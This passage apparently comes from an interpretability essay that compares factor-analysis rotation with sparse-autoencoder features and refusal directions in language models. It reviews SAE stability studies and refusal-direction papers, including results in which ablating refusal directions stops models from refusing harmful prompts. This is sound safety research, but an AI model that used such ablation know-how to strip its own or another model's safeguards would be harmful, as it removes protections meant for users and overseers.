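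Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four of 2,304 more basic ones. For example, the direction for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany and a few others, including one for words that start with a capital E. Given such a breakdown, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

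However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A vector can also be a sum of others without the model computing the parts separately. The result is good evidence that SAE features overlap in meaningful ways, but weaker evidence that "scientist" is a more basic unit than "Einstein".

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do settle the choice of axes. They prove that, if a true dictionary exists and the sparsity is set correctly, larger SAEs should recover more of the dictionary's features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, whereas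 principal components usually shared none, and at most 15%.

This persistence across dictionary sizes is the kind of invariance Thurstone wanted from a factor, and it suggests that many common features do not depend on the choice of size. It is also compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding that small SAEs are incomplete. But persistence does not show that a feature is a unit of the model's computation, because a pattern could reappear at every size simply because it is very common in text.

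### What reappears across 96 runs

Comparing two SAEs shows how many features they share but gives little information about any particular feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active at a time. The runs differed only in their starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The share of those 95 with a match is the feature's reappearance rate.

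The paper calls a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% (a match in at least 91 runs) and unstable if it was at most 5% (a match in no more than four). The average rate was about 75%, and relatively few features fell in the middle. The paper gives two sets of figures for this setting, with 45 or 52% of features stable and 8 or 10% unstable. These figures are more favourable than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because this test compares only decoder directions.

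Unstable features mostly responded to spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases, such as "no longer", and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The share of unstable features fell at first with longer training, but levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

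Gerasimov and colleagues found the main subspace spanned by one run's unstable features. This subspace accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for those of the first run, so the features were not random directions. The researchers suggest that different runs often produce different axes for the same region, as different rotations do in factor analysis.

To check that this could happen, they built an artificial dataset with 32 dimensions and 100 true features, eight of them active at a time. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, although the SAEs found a similar subspace each time.

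The artificial case is convincing, but the evidence that GPT-2 works the same way is weaker. The unstable features had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they occupy, of about 450 to 500 out of 768 (59 to 65%), compared with about 620 for the stable features. That region has far more dimensions than a plane, and finding it again in another run doesn't show that small groups of features are rotating within small subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

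Another of their tests complicates the comparison with rotation. In the artificial data, they selected examples in which the SAE used just one unstable feature, added the SAE's error back to that feature's direction and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true directions than the SAE's features were, so the data contained information about the axes that the SAE had failed to use. A psychologist who has only correlations has no such information to recover. The method required knowing that the plane contained 20 features, which a researcher studying a real model would not know.

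### Stability depends on the type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
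| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gave by far the most stable features and the worst reconstruction. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity, fell between L1 and TopK on both measures. Greater stability did not always come with worse reconstruction. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features, although it used 93 active features instead of 80.

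The share of unstable features also varied by model. On Gemma 2 2B, it was at most 4.2% at every layer and dictionary size tested. On one layer of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% with 16,384 features to 46.8% with 65,536. A claim that SAE features are stable or unstable therefore needs to specify the model, layer, dictionary size and type of SAE.

### Randomly initialised transformers as a control

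An SAE feature can have a clear meaning even if the model did not learn it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability scores and reconstruction errors similar to those of SAEs for the trained models. An untrained network still passes on some of the structure of its input text, and an SAE can find describable patterns in that structure.

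Reappearance is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though features could still receive high interpretability scores. The trained model's stable features therefore depend on something GPT-2 learned. This control supports them as a group, but it doesn't show that each one is a separate unit.

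### A proposal for identifiable SAEs

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to design SAEs that give the same result every time they are trained. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data would produce nearly the same directions and codes, after reordering the features and reversing some signs. Researchers can check this on a real model even though they don't know its true features.

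The definition includes the codes because a fixed dictionary may not determine them. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a dictionary that has four directions in one plane. For example, if the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, and also the sum of the third and fourth. Both codes use two features and have no error, so two SAEs with identical dictionaries could represent the same activation with different active features.

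The proposed remedy is to require that Dz has about the same length as z for any code z that uses only the features active in two observed activations. The example fails this condition because the difference between its two codes is (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1), which D maps to zero. Two SAEs that satisfy the condition and have low reconstruction error provably nearly agree, provided that the features occur in varied combinations and strengths.

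The assumption about strengths changed after the paper was accepted. While formalising the proof in the language Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, the researchers found that their original assumption was too weak. The new one requires the strengths of k active features to vary in k independent ways. A perfect circle would violate it, because two features are active but the activation can move only along a curve. Nelson and colleagues regard such cases as pathological. The circles and curved surfaces in Llama suggest that these cases deserve more attention, although any variation in a circle's radius could satisfy the assumption.

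The new SAEs allow negative strengths, add a penalty that favours the length condition and, in one version, compute the code in five steps instead of one. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions, these changes raised the average cosine between matched directions from 0.61 to 0.999. They also raised the overlap between the sets of active features (the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either) from 0.11 to 0.997.

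The results on Pythia-160M were much weaker. The standard TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.81 and an overlap of 0.40. Allowing negative strengths raised these to 0.87 and 0.63, but the five-step version, which was almost perfect on artificial data, scored 0.80 and 0.38. It also had the lowest reconstruction error, so better fit did not bring better agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck. Alternatively, the activations may not be sums of a few fixed directions, in which case no true dictionary of this kind would exist.

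### Why agreement is not enough

Nelson and colleagues describe agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding true features. If two SAEs give incompatible lists of features, at most one list can be the unique correct one. But runs can agree and still be wrong. Varimax gave the same incorrect answer for Thurstone's boxes from every starting point, and two SAEs that tend to learn combinations would both learn "blue square".

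Researchers can also increase agreement by adding a preference of their own, such as one for small weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of features that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, and the percentages count only the survivors. With 40 active features, 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. This is a real improvement, but proportionally much smaller than the rise in the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a suitable dictionary size.

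### Whether the useful features are the stable ones

A defender of SAEs can accept all this and reply that the unstable features hardly matter. Gerasimov and colleagues support this view well. They switched off randomly chosen stable features in some trials and four times as many unstable ones in others, which more than made up for the unstable features being active less than half as often. Switching off the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while switching off the stable ones did much more damage. They also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE.

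This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a description of most of what a layer contains, but a weaker defence of any particular feature. The experiments measure usefulness by averaging over ordinary web text, where common patterns count most. A feature active only on dangerous requests could have almost no effect on those averages and still determine whether a chat model refuses. GPT-2 has no refusal training, so stable features found in it aren't evidence of whether refusal features are stable.

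The threshold for a match is also loose for a question about rotation. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and in the example of the four mental tests, a turn of 45 degrees was enough to change a verbal factor into a general one. In 768 dimensions, such a match is far closer than chance would produce, but it does not fix an axis precisely. Fewer features counted as stable under stricter thresholds.

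Researchers have found SAE features that affect refusal. Anyone who wants to treat one of them as a basic unit should report how often that feature reappears across seeds, dictionary sizes and types of SAE, and how close the matches are. Even a feature that reappears reliably could be a stable combination of simpler features, so they would also have to rule that out. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, which seems right for refusal features until someone has done these tests.

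## Correlated factors, general factors and eleven refusal directions

Most of the rotations so far have kept the axes at right angles. That may be a poor fit for refusal if different kinds of refusal resemble one another. Psychologists had the same problem with mental abilities, which nearly always correlate. They learned to describe the same scores with correlated factors, uncorrelated factors, or a general factor plus a remainder. Joad and colleagues have published the angles between eleven refusal directions in one language model, so we can try similar descriptions on them.

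### Factors at an angle

Psychologists call factors oblique when they are allowed to correlate. If each factor has variance one, the correlations are the entries of Φ in the covariance formula ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ. When the factors are drawn as axes, the cosine of the angle between two axes equals the correlation between those factors, so a correlation of 0.5 puts the axes 60 degrees apart.

Two different numbers then connect a test to a factor. The pattern weight, an entry of Λ, is the amount by which the test score changes when that factor rises by one and the other factors stay fixed. The structure correlation is the plain correlation between the test and the factor. Because the unique parts are uncorrelated with the factors,

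Cov(x, f) = Cov(Λf + ε, f) = ΛΦ

If the factors are uncorrelated, Φ is the identity matrix and the two numbers are equal. Penn State's course page *Final Communalities* covers this case and gives the covariance between a variable and a factor as the loading.

Suppose that verbal and spatial ability in the four-test example correlate at 0.5. Vocabulary has pattern weights of 0.8 on the verbal factor and 0 on the spatial one, but its structure correlations are 0.8 and 0.4. The 0.4 arises because people with high verbal ability tend to have high spatial ability too. Vocabulary tests require no spatial ability, though someone who saw only the structure correlations might conclude that they require some. The drawback of pattern weights is that they depend on the other factors in the model. If a psychologist replaces the spatial factor with a different one, vocabulary's weight on the verbal factor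 can change, while its correlation with the verbal factor stays the same.

### Classifier weights and mean differences

Classifier weights differ from a difference in means in a similar way. A classifier weight gives a coordinate's contribution when the other coordinates are held fixed, whereas a difference in means measures each coordinate separately. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned neuroscientists against reading classifier weights as if they were differences in means. A surgeon who used classifier weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

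In one of their examples, two recording channels measure a brain in two conditions. The first channel averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, and the second averages zero in both. The noise in the two channels has a covariance matrix with rows (1.02, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it gives twice as much weight to the second channel, which carries no information about the condition. As in Marks and Tegmark's example, the second channel helps to cancel noise in the first. The classifier's output correlates at 0.92 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

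Haufe and colleagues distinguish forward models, which explain the data by underlying signals (x = As + ε), from backward models, which estimate the signals from the data (ŝ = Wᵀx). The factor model is a forward model and a classifier is a backward one. They convert the weights W into a forward model's loadings A with the formula

A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data and Σŝ that of the estimated signals. The product ΣₓW is the covariance between the channels and the estimated signals, so it corresponds to structure. Multiplying by Σŝ⁻¹ then turns structure into pattern. In the example, with equally common conditions, Σₓ has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by the weights (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), and dividing by the variance of the output, which is also 2.67, gives (1, 0). The second channel drops out, as it should.

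For a single yes-or-no label, the forward model's loadings are the difference in means, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows for concept directions in neural networks. If a share q of the inputs is labeled yes, the covariance between the activations and the label is q(1 − q) times the difference in means. The loadings are this covariance divided by the label's variance, which is also q(1 − q), so they equal the difference in means.

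When two labels are correlated, a difference in means corresponds to the factor structure rather than the factor pattern. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones, harmfulness adds a vector h to the activations, and refusal adds a vector r. Then 90% of the prompts it refuses are harmful, compared with 10% of those it answers, so the difference in means for refusal is r + 0.8h. Regressing the activations on both labels would recover r and h separately, but only if their effects are additive and the prompts include harmful ones that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

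### From correlated factors to a general factor

If factors correlate, a psychologist can analyse their correlations in turn and look for factors behind the factors. Thurstone called these second-order factors. In the simplest case, each ability is the sum of a general part and a remainder:

fₖ = γₖg + uₖ

Here g is the general factor, γₖ is its weight in ability k, and the remainders uₖ are uncorrelated with g and with one another. The correlation between two abilities is then γ₁γ₂. Equal weights of 0.71 would produce a correlation of 0.5 between verbal and spatial ability.

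In 1957 John Schmid and John Leiman described how to calculate each test's loading on the general factor, g. Their method is to substitute the equation for fₖ into the factor model and multiply out. If the remainder is rescaled to variance one, a test with a pattern weight of λ on ability k has a loading of λγₖ on g and λ√(1 − γₖ²) on the remainder.

| Test | Verbal | Spatial | General | Verbal remainder | Spatial remainder |
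|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Reading | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Puzzles | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Mazes | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

The first two columns describe two correlated factors and the last three describe three uncorrelated ones, but both give the same correlations. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and puzzles is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 with the correlated factors and 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32 with the uncorrelated ones.

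This replaces two factors with three, so it is not a rotation. It also leaves γ₁ and γ₂ undetermined, since any pair whose product is 0.5 would fit. With three abilities, the correlations determine the weights, as long as one general factor accounts for those correlations. The loadings are also constrained, because all tests of the same ability have the same ratio of general loading to remainder loading. A bifactor model drops this constraint and lets each test have its own loading on the general factor and on one group factor. It usually fits better because of this extra freedom, so a better fit is only weak evidence that a general factor exists.

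### What positive correlations prove

Spearman thought g might be a kind of mental energy. In his 1933 address, Thurstone agreed that a common factor of intelligence was a legitimate assumption, because all intelligence tests correlate positively. But he said its exact definition changes from one set of tests to another. He repeated his objection to Spearman's choice of perceptual tests when he discussed William Brown, who had analysed twenty tests, treated the perceptual cluster as g and attributed the rest to verbal ability.

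If all the tests correlate positively with each other, for whatever reason, they all load positively on the first axis. This axis is the direction of greatest variance, v, which maximises the sum of rᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs of tests, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests i and j. If v had both positive and negative entries, making them all positive would increase every negative term and reduce none. So the entries of v must all have the same sign.

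The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations between tests could be positive without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has a large number of small independent elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If there are 10,000 elements, and one test uses 4,000 and another uses 1,000, the tests will share about 400, and their correlation will be 400/√(4,000 × 1,000) = 0.2. In general, tests that use shares p and q of the elements have a correlation of about √(pq). A single factor with loadings √p and √q would produce the same correlation. Spearman's theory and Thomson's predict the same table of correlations, so we can't decide between them by analysing that table.

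Thurstone pictured the tests as lying within a cone. An axis through the middle of the cone is a general factor, but it forces every other axis to have some negative loadings. He found it hard to say what a negative ability would be, so he preferred axes along the edges and called the central one fictitious. This argument has little force for a language model, because a contrast between two kinds of refusal is a valid direction in activation space and a researcher can steer the model in either direction along it.

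### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues took prompts from four datasets and sorted them into eleven categories of request that a model should decline or not simply answer. Seven concern safety: general harmful requests, a second set of harmful requests from the CoCoNot dataset, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and a category named over-refusal. The other four, all from CoCoNot, are requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person (humanizing requests). For each category, they computed a difference in means between 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones.

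The latest version of the paper covers Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, but its table of cosines is only for Gemma. The cosines range from −0.06 (about 94 degrees), between over-refusal and incomplete requests, to 0.92 (about 24 degrees), between hate speech and crime. Clustering the directions separated the seven safety categories from the other four.

The choice of prompts within a category explains little of this spread. Directions built from new sets of 32 prompts from the same category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with one another. Changing the dataset has a larger effect. The researchers built directions from harmful prompts that the model refused and benign ones that it answered, and compared those from their large training set with one from XSTest, a dataset of unsafe requests and harmless ones that look similar. The average cosine was only 0.70, even though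 the contrast was nominally the same. In the main table, the CoCoNot safety direction is also closer to the direction for CoCoNot's indeterminate requests (0.72) than to the one for the other general set of harmful requests (0.66). Some of the differences between categories are therefore probably differences between datasets.

The name of the over-refusal direction may be misleading. The paper's main description suggests that this direction, which comes from XSTest, contrasts harmless prompts that sound dangerous with ordinary harmless ones. According to the appendix, however, the prompts on the refusal side are XSTest's 200 unsafe requests. If so, the direction separates unsafe requests from harmless prompts that resemble them.

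Another comparison raises doubt about whether these are refusal directions at all. Joad and colleagues computed a direction by contrasting benign prompts that the model refused with benign prompts that it answered, and its cosine with the standard direction was only about 0.10. They conclude that the standard direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and benign prompts.

The researchers checked whether the categories differ only in topic. A language model sorted the prompts into 18 subjects, and each category covered many of these subjects. The researchers also had a model rewrite prompts so that the topic stayed the same but a different kind of refusal became appropriate. One set of rewrites turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities. Steering along a direction rebuilt from these rewrites raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from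 6 to 26 out of 50. Three sets that turned other prompts into safety requests added only 4 to 7 safety refusals, and the remaining two sets did not increase the intended kind of refusal. This is decent evidence that topic is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

### One control with different strengths and styles

The directions differ in angle, but Joad and colleagues report that steering along any of them has nearly the same effect. At the highest steering strength, the Gemma model refused 98 to 100% of harmful prompts and 88 to 100% of benign ones, whichever direction they used.

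That agreement means little by itself, because any direction that makes a model refuse everything will give the same result. Results at intermediate strengths are more informative. At three tenths of the highest strength, steering along the four directions outside the safety group made Gemma refuse 38 to 40% of benign prompts, while steering along the safety directions made it refuse 56 to 82%. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strength.

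The directions differ less in their trade-off between refusing harmful and benign prompts than in the strength they need. At the settings where Gemma refused 65 to 71% of benign prompts, it refused 95 to 100% of harmful ones for six directions, three from each group. The non-safety directions needed twice the strength. This supports the idea of a shared trade-off, but Gemma already refused at least 89% of harmful prompts at the weakest strength tested, so there was little room for differences to appear.

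The starting point of these curves is also uncertain. The researchers chose the test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of the harmful and half of the benign ones, and they plot both curves from 50%. But when they ran an unsteered Llama model on such a set, it refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the benign ones. In Gemma, the weakest steering apparently cut refusals of benign prompts from 50% to between 20% and 29%, even though the direction should increase refusal. The most likely explanation is that the real baseline was not 50%.

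The directions differed most in the kind of refusal they produced. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete requests replied, "I can't understand what you're saying". The researchers classified the responses to 25 harmful prompts for each direction. In Gemma, the humanizing direction always produced refusals about the model's own limitations, while the direction for inappropriate topics always produced refusals about safety or ethics. In Llama, however, the most common kind of refusal under the humanizing direction concerned safety. In Qwen, steering along the direction for incomplete requests most often led to no refusal. Qwen had refused all these prompts without steering, so the direction did not work as a control for refusal in that model.

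The directions are almost interchangeable for steering but far from it for ablation. In Gemma, ablating one safety direction left refusal rates of 0 to 15% in the safety categories and 34 to 45% in the other four. When the researchers ablated each category's direction in turn and tested the model on prompts from all categories, ablation removed between 1 and 92% of refusals in Qwen-7B and between 0 and 14% in Gemma. We would expect these differences if each direction mixes something that controls refusal with a good deal that doesn't.

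### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects of steering to a common set of SAE features. They used existing SAEs with 16,384 features for three layers of Gemma. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that differed most in how often they activated on harmful prompts the model refused and benign prompts it answered. Steering along an average of the ten top-ranked features also made the model refuse more often, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

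The size of the shared core is unclear. The latest version reports that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all eleven lists. Its tables of pairwise overlaps contradict this, because some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features, and any feature in all eleven lists must be shared by every pair. An earlier version gave 421 to 591, which is consistent with the pairwise tables. Even those counts are far higher than chance would produce if all 16,384 features were equally likely to appear. But if only a small share of the features are active at the token in question, long lists would overlap heavily whether or not the categories had much in common.

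Other features were specific to one category. In the last of the three layers, 106 of the 1,000 features for incomplete requests appeared in no other list, compared with six for hate speech. Some of the category-specific features responded to requests for pictures or audio transcriptions.

If the core is real, it resembles Thomson's account more than Spearman's. Hundreds of shared features would give the directions positive cosines without any single feature for refusal in general. The features' labels also depend on the set of examples, as the meaning of a general factor does. A language model labelled feature 550 "Commissioned public-harm communications" when it saw examples from all the datasets, and "Unsupported modality request" when it saw only CoCoNot's.

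### Three descriptions of the same directions

Joad and colleagues do not factor their table of cosines, but it contains all the numbers needed to do so. Thurstone's *Multiple Factor Analysis* (1931) gives a method simple enough to do by hand. The method treats correlations as cosines of the angles between points on Thurstone's ball and runs the first axis through the average of the points. In its simplest form, a test's loading on this axis is the sum of its column in the correlation table, including 1 for its correlation with itself, divided by the square root of the sum of the whole table.

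The entries in the table of cosines sum to 71.8, and each direction's loading is its column sum divided by the square root of that total, 8.47. The CoCoNot safety column sums to 8.15, so its loading is 8.15/8.47 = 0.96. The over-refusal column sums to 4.80, which gives the lowest loading, 0.57. All eleven loadings are positive, and their squares average 0.61, so this general axis accounts for about 61% of the directions' squared length.

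Thurstone's 1931 rule would give only one axis here, because it derives a second factor only from tests that have a correlation below 0.5 with the most representative test, and every direction has a cosine of at least 0.55 with CoCoNot safety. But one axis is not enough, since it predicts a cosine of 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34 between over-refusal and incomplete requests, and the actual cosine is −0.06. A later form of the method subtracts the first axis from every direction, reverses the signs of one group, and averages what remains. Reversing the four non-safety categories gives a second axis that contrasts safety refusals with requests the model cannot properly answer. This axis accounts for another 16%.

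We can then rotate these two axes by 45 degrees or replace them with the averages of the two groups. These averages have a cosine of 0.56, so they are about 56 degrees apart. The table shows all three descriptions, and its last two columns contain pattern weights.

| Category | General | Contrast | Safety, at 90° | Cannot answer, at 90° | Safety, at 56° | Cannot answer, at 56° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
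| General harm | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| Over-refusal | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.93 | −0.39 |
| CoCoNot safety | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Hate speech | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Crime | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Professional advice | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
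| Humanizing | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.81 |
| Incomplete | 0.60 | −0.56 | 0.03 | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| Indeterminate | 0.79 | −0.48 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Unsupported | 0.74 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.86 |

The first description has one general refusal direction and a contrast, the second has two unrelated kinds of refusal, and the third has two related kinds. All three span the same plane. The general axis comes from adding the two groups and the contrast from subtracting one from the other, so both are combinations of the two group averages. Each description therefore accounts for the same 77% of the squared length, and we cannot tell from these cosines whether Gemma has one kind of refusal or two.

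The crime direction has a pattern weight of zero on the axis given by the average of the four non-safety directions, but its cosine with that axis is 0.54. The cosine comes entirely from the angle between the two axes, just as the vocabulary test correlated with spatial ability without requiring any. Without the distinction between pattern and structure, the cosine would look like a substantial overlap with requests that the model can't answer.

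Thurstone's preference for simple structure would favour the correlated description. Six of its 22 weights are smaller than 0.1 in absolute value, compared with two in each of the other descriptions. Part of this advantage comes from using group averages as the axes, which forces each group's weights on the other group's axis to average zero. Those weights could still have varied widely, but most are close to zero.

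The steering results give a reason for choosing axes that does not come from the cosines. If the general axis controlled refusal, the directions that load most heavily on it should have the strongest effect. Yet the over-refusal direction, which has the lowest general loading, raised refusals of benign prompts faster than any of the four non-safety directions. Across all eleven directions, the share of benign prompts refused at three tenths of the highest strength correlates at 0.84 with the loading on the right-angled safety axis and at 0.44 with the loading on the general axis. The comparison uses only eleven points from one model, and half of the test prompts were harmful, which may favour safety directions. Still, it suggests that the average of all the refusal directions is not the best guess at what steering acts on.

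A second-order general factor could also lie behind the two kinds of refusal. It would not lie in the plane, because the Schmid–Leiman method turns two correlated axes into three uncorrelated ones. Activation space has enough dimensions for a third axis, but the cosines do not determine its direction, so anyone claiming that this general factor exists would need other evidence to find it.

### How the general direction depends on the categories

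The general axis is an average, so it moves when the categories change, even if the model stays the same. Without the four non-safety categories, it would turn by 19 degrees, and crime would replace CoCoNot safety as the category with the highest loading. Without the seven safety categories, it would turn 36 degrees the other way, and indeterminate requests would have the highest loading. If the researchers had split each of the four non-safety categories into two nearly identical ones, the axis would turn by 10 degrees and the loading of over-refusal would fall from 0.57 to 0.46. Thurstone's complaint about g applies equally to a refusal direction averaged over the available datasets.

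Treating cosines as correlations also has limits. A correlation between tests describes how scores vary together across people, while a cosine here compares two vectors across the coordinates of the residual stream, and its value depends on how one measures lengths and angles in that space. The method above puts ones on the diagonal of the table, which leaves no room for a unique part in each direction. The encyclopedia entry *Factor analysis* describes this kind of analysis as a computation and not a model, so the percentages summarise the directions without testing a theory about them.

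The shared benign prompts are a more serious problem. Every direction except over-refusal subtracts an average drawn from the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the averages for the refused categories had nothing in common with one another or with the benign average, so that all these vectors were at right angles, and suppose they were equally long. If a and b are the averages for two refused categories and c is the benign average, the directions a − c and b − c would have a dot product of |c|² and a squared length of 2|c|² each, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Eleven such directions would each have a loading of 0.74 on a general axis, which would account for 55% of their squared length, compared with 61% for the actual directions.

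The shared pool of benign prompts could account for much of the general axis, but not for the division into two groups, because on its own it would make all the cosines equal. Over-refusal, the only direction with its own benign prompts, does have the lowest general loading, but the loading for incomplete requests is almost as low even though they use the shared pool. Recomputing the table with a separate set of benign prompts for each category would show how much of the general axis remains.

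## How many directions control refusal

The cosines between the eleven refusal directions were equally consistent with one kind of refusal and with two. Experiments that intervene on a model have not settled the number of directions either, with published answers ranging from one to infinitely many. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things: the dimensions of the smallest subspace that controls refusal, the vectors that each control it alone, or the mechanisms that contribute to refusal without affecting one another.

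In the invented model with two coordinates, the number of directions depends on what is counted. The model refuses when the sum of its coordinates exceeds 4, and harmful prompts sit at (3, 3). A single dimension is enough to control refusal, because refusal depends only on the sum. Many vectors pass both the ablation test and the addition test. Ablating a direction at an angle θ to the horizontal axis lowers the sum from 6 to 3(1 − sin 2θ), which is at most 4 for every angle between about −10 and 100 degrees. Adding enough of any of these directions to a harmless prompt raises the sum above 4. If earlier layers compute the two coordinates separately, the model also has two mechanisms, because ablating one coordinate leaves the other unchanged.

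### Cones in which every direction works

Wollschläger and colleagues require two properties of a refusal direction. Adding more of it should steadily raise the probability of a refusal, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, without changing how it responds to harmless ones. They then search for regions of activation space in which every direction has both properties.

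The regions are cones. Each cone is built from N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N and contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. Negative weights are a problem because subtracting one refusal direction from another can cancel the effect. In the invented model, for example, adding (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged.

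This restriction removes much of the freedom to rotate. Two uncorrelated factors can be rotated by any angle, but rotating the edges of a quarter-plane by 45 degrees moves one of them outside it. The edges are the only N directions in such a cone that are all at right angles to one another, because two non-negative combinations have a dot product of zero only if they share none of the b's. If researchers knew the exact cone, they could identify its edges, but not their order.

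They found one cone that fits inside the set of working directions, but the set may be larger than the cone. In the invented model, the set spans about 110 degrees, so a 90-degree cone could turn by almost 10 degrees either way and still contain only working directions.

Even a fixed cone does not determine a single direction, since every direction in it has the required properties. A researcher could choose the direction with the strongest effect, but that direction can differ between steering and ablation. If refusal depends on a weighted sum w·x, where x is the prompt's activation, the strongest direction for steering is w. The strongest direction for ablation lies halfway between w and x, because ablating a unit direction r reduces the sum by (x·r)(w·r).

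Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how well ablating each one suppressed refusal. As the number of dimensions rose, the weakest directions became much less effective, and this happened at fewer dimensions in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the decline was already large at five dimensions. The number of dimensions a model supports therefore depends on how many weak directions one accepts.

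The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct refusal directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But 1,536 dimensions can hold far more than five directions at right angles to each other, so lack of space is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A similar decline would occur if refusal depended on a single sum of N coordinates and harmful prompts had the same value on each. Ablating the direction through the middle of the cone would remove the whole sum, while ablating an edge would remove only 1/N of it. Ablation would therefore weaken first at the edges, and weaken more there as N grows. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that the edges tend to degrade first. Steering should work along more directions, since a large enough push along any direction that raises the sum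 will cause a refusal. In their results, most directions in the larger Qwen cones could still induce refusal. The size of the largest working cone therefore does not reliably indicate the number of mechanisms.

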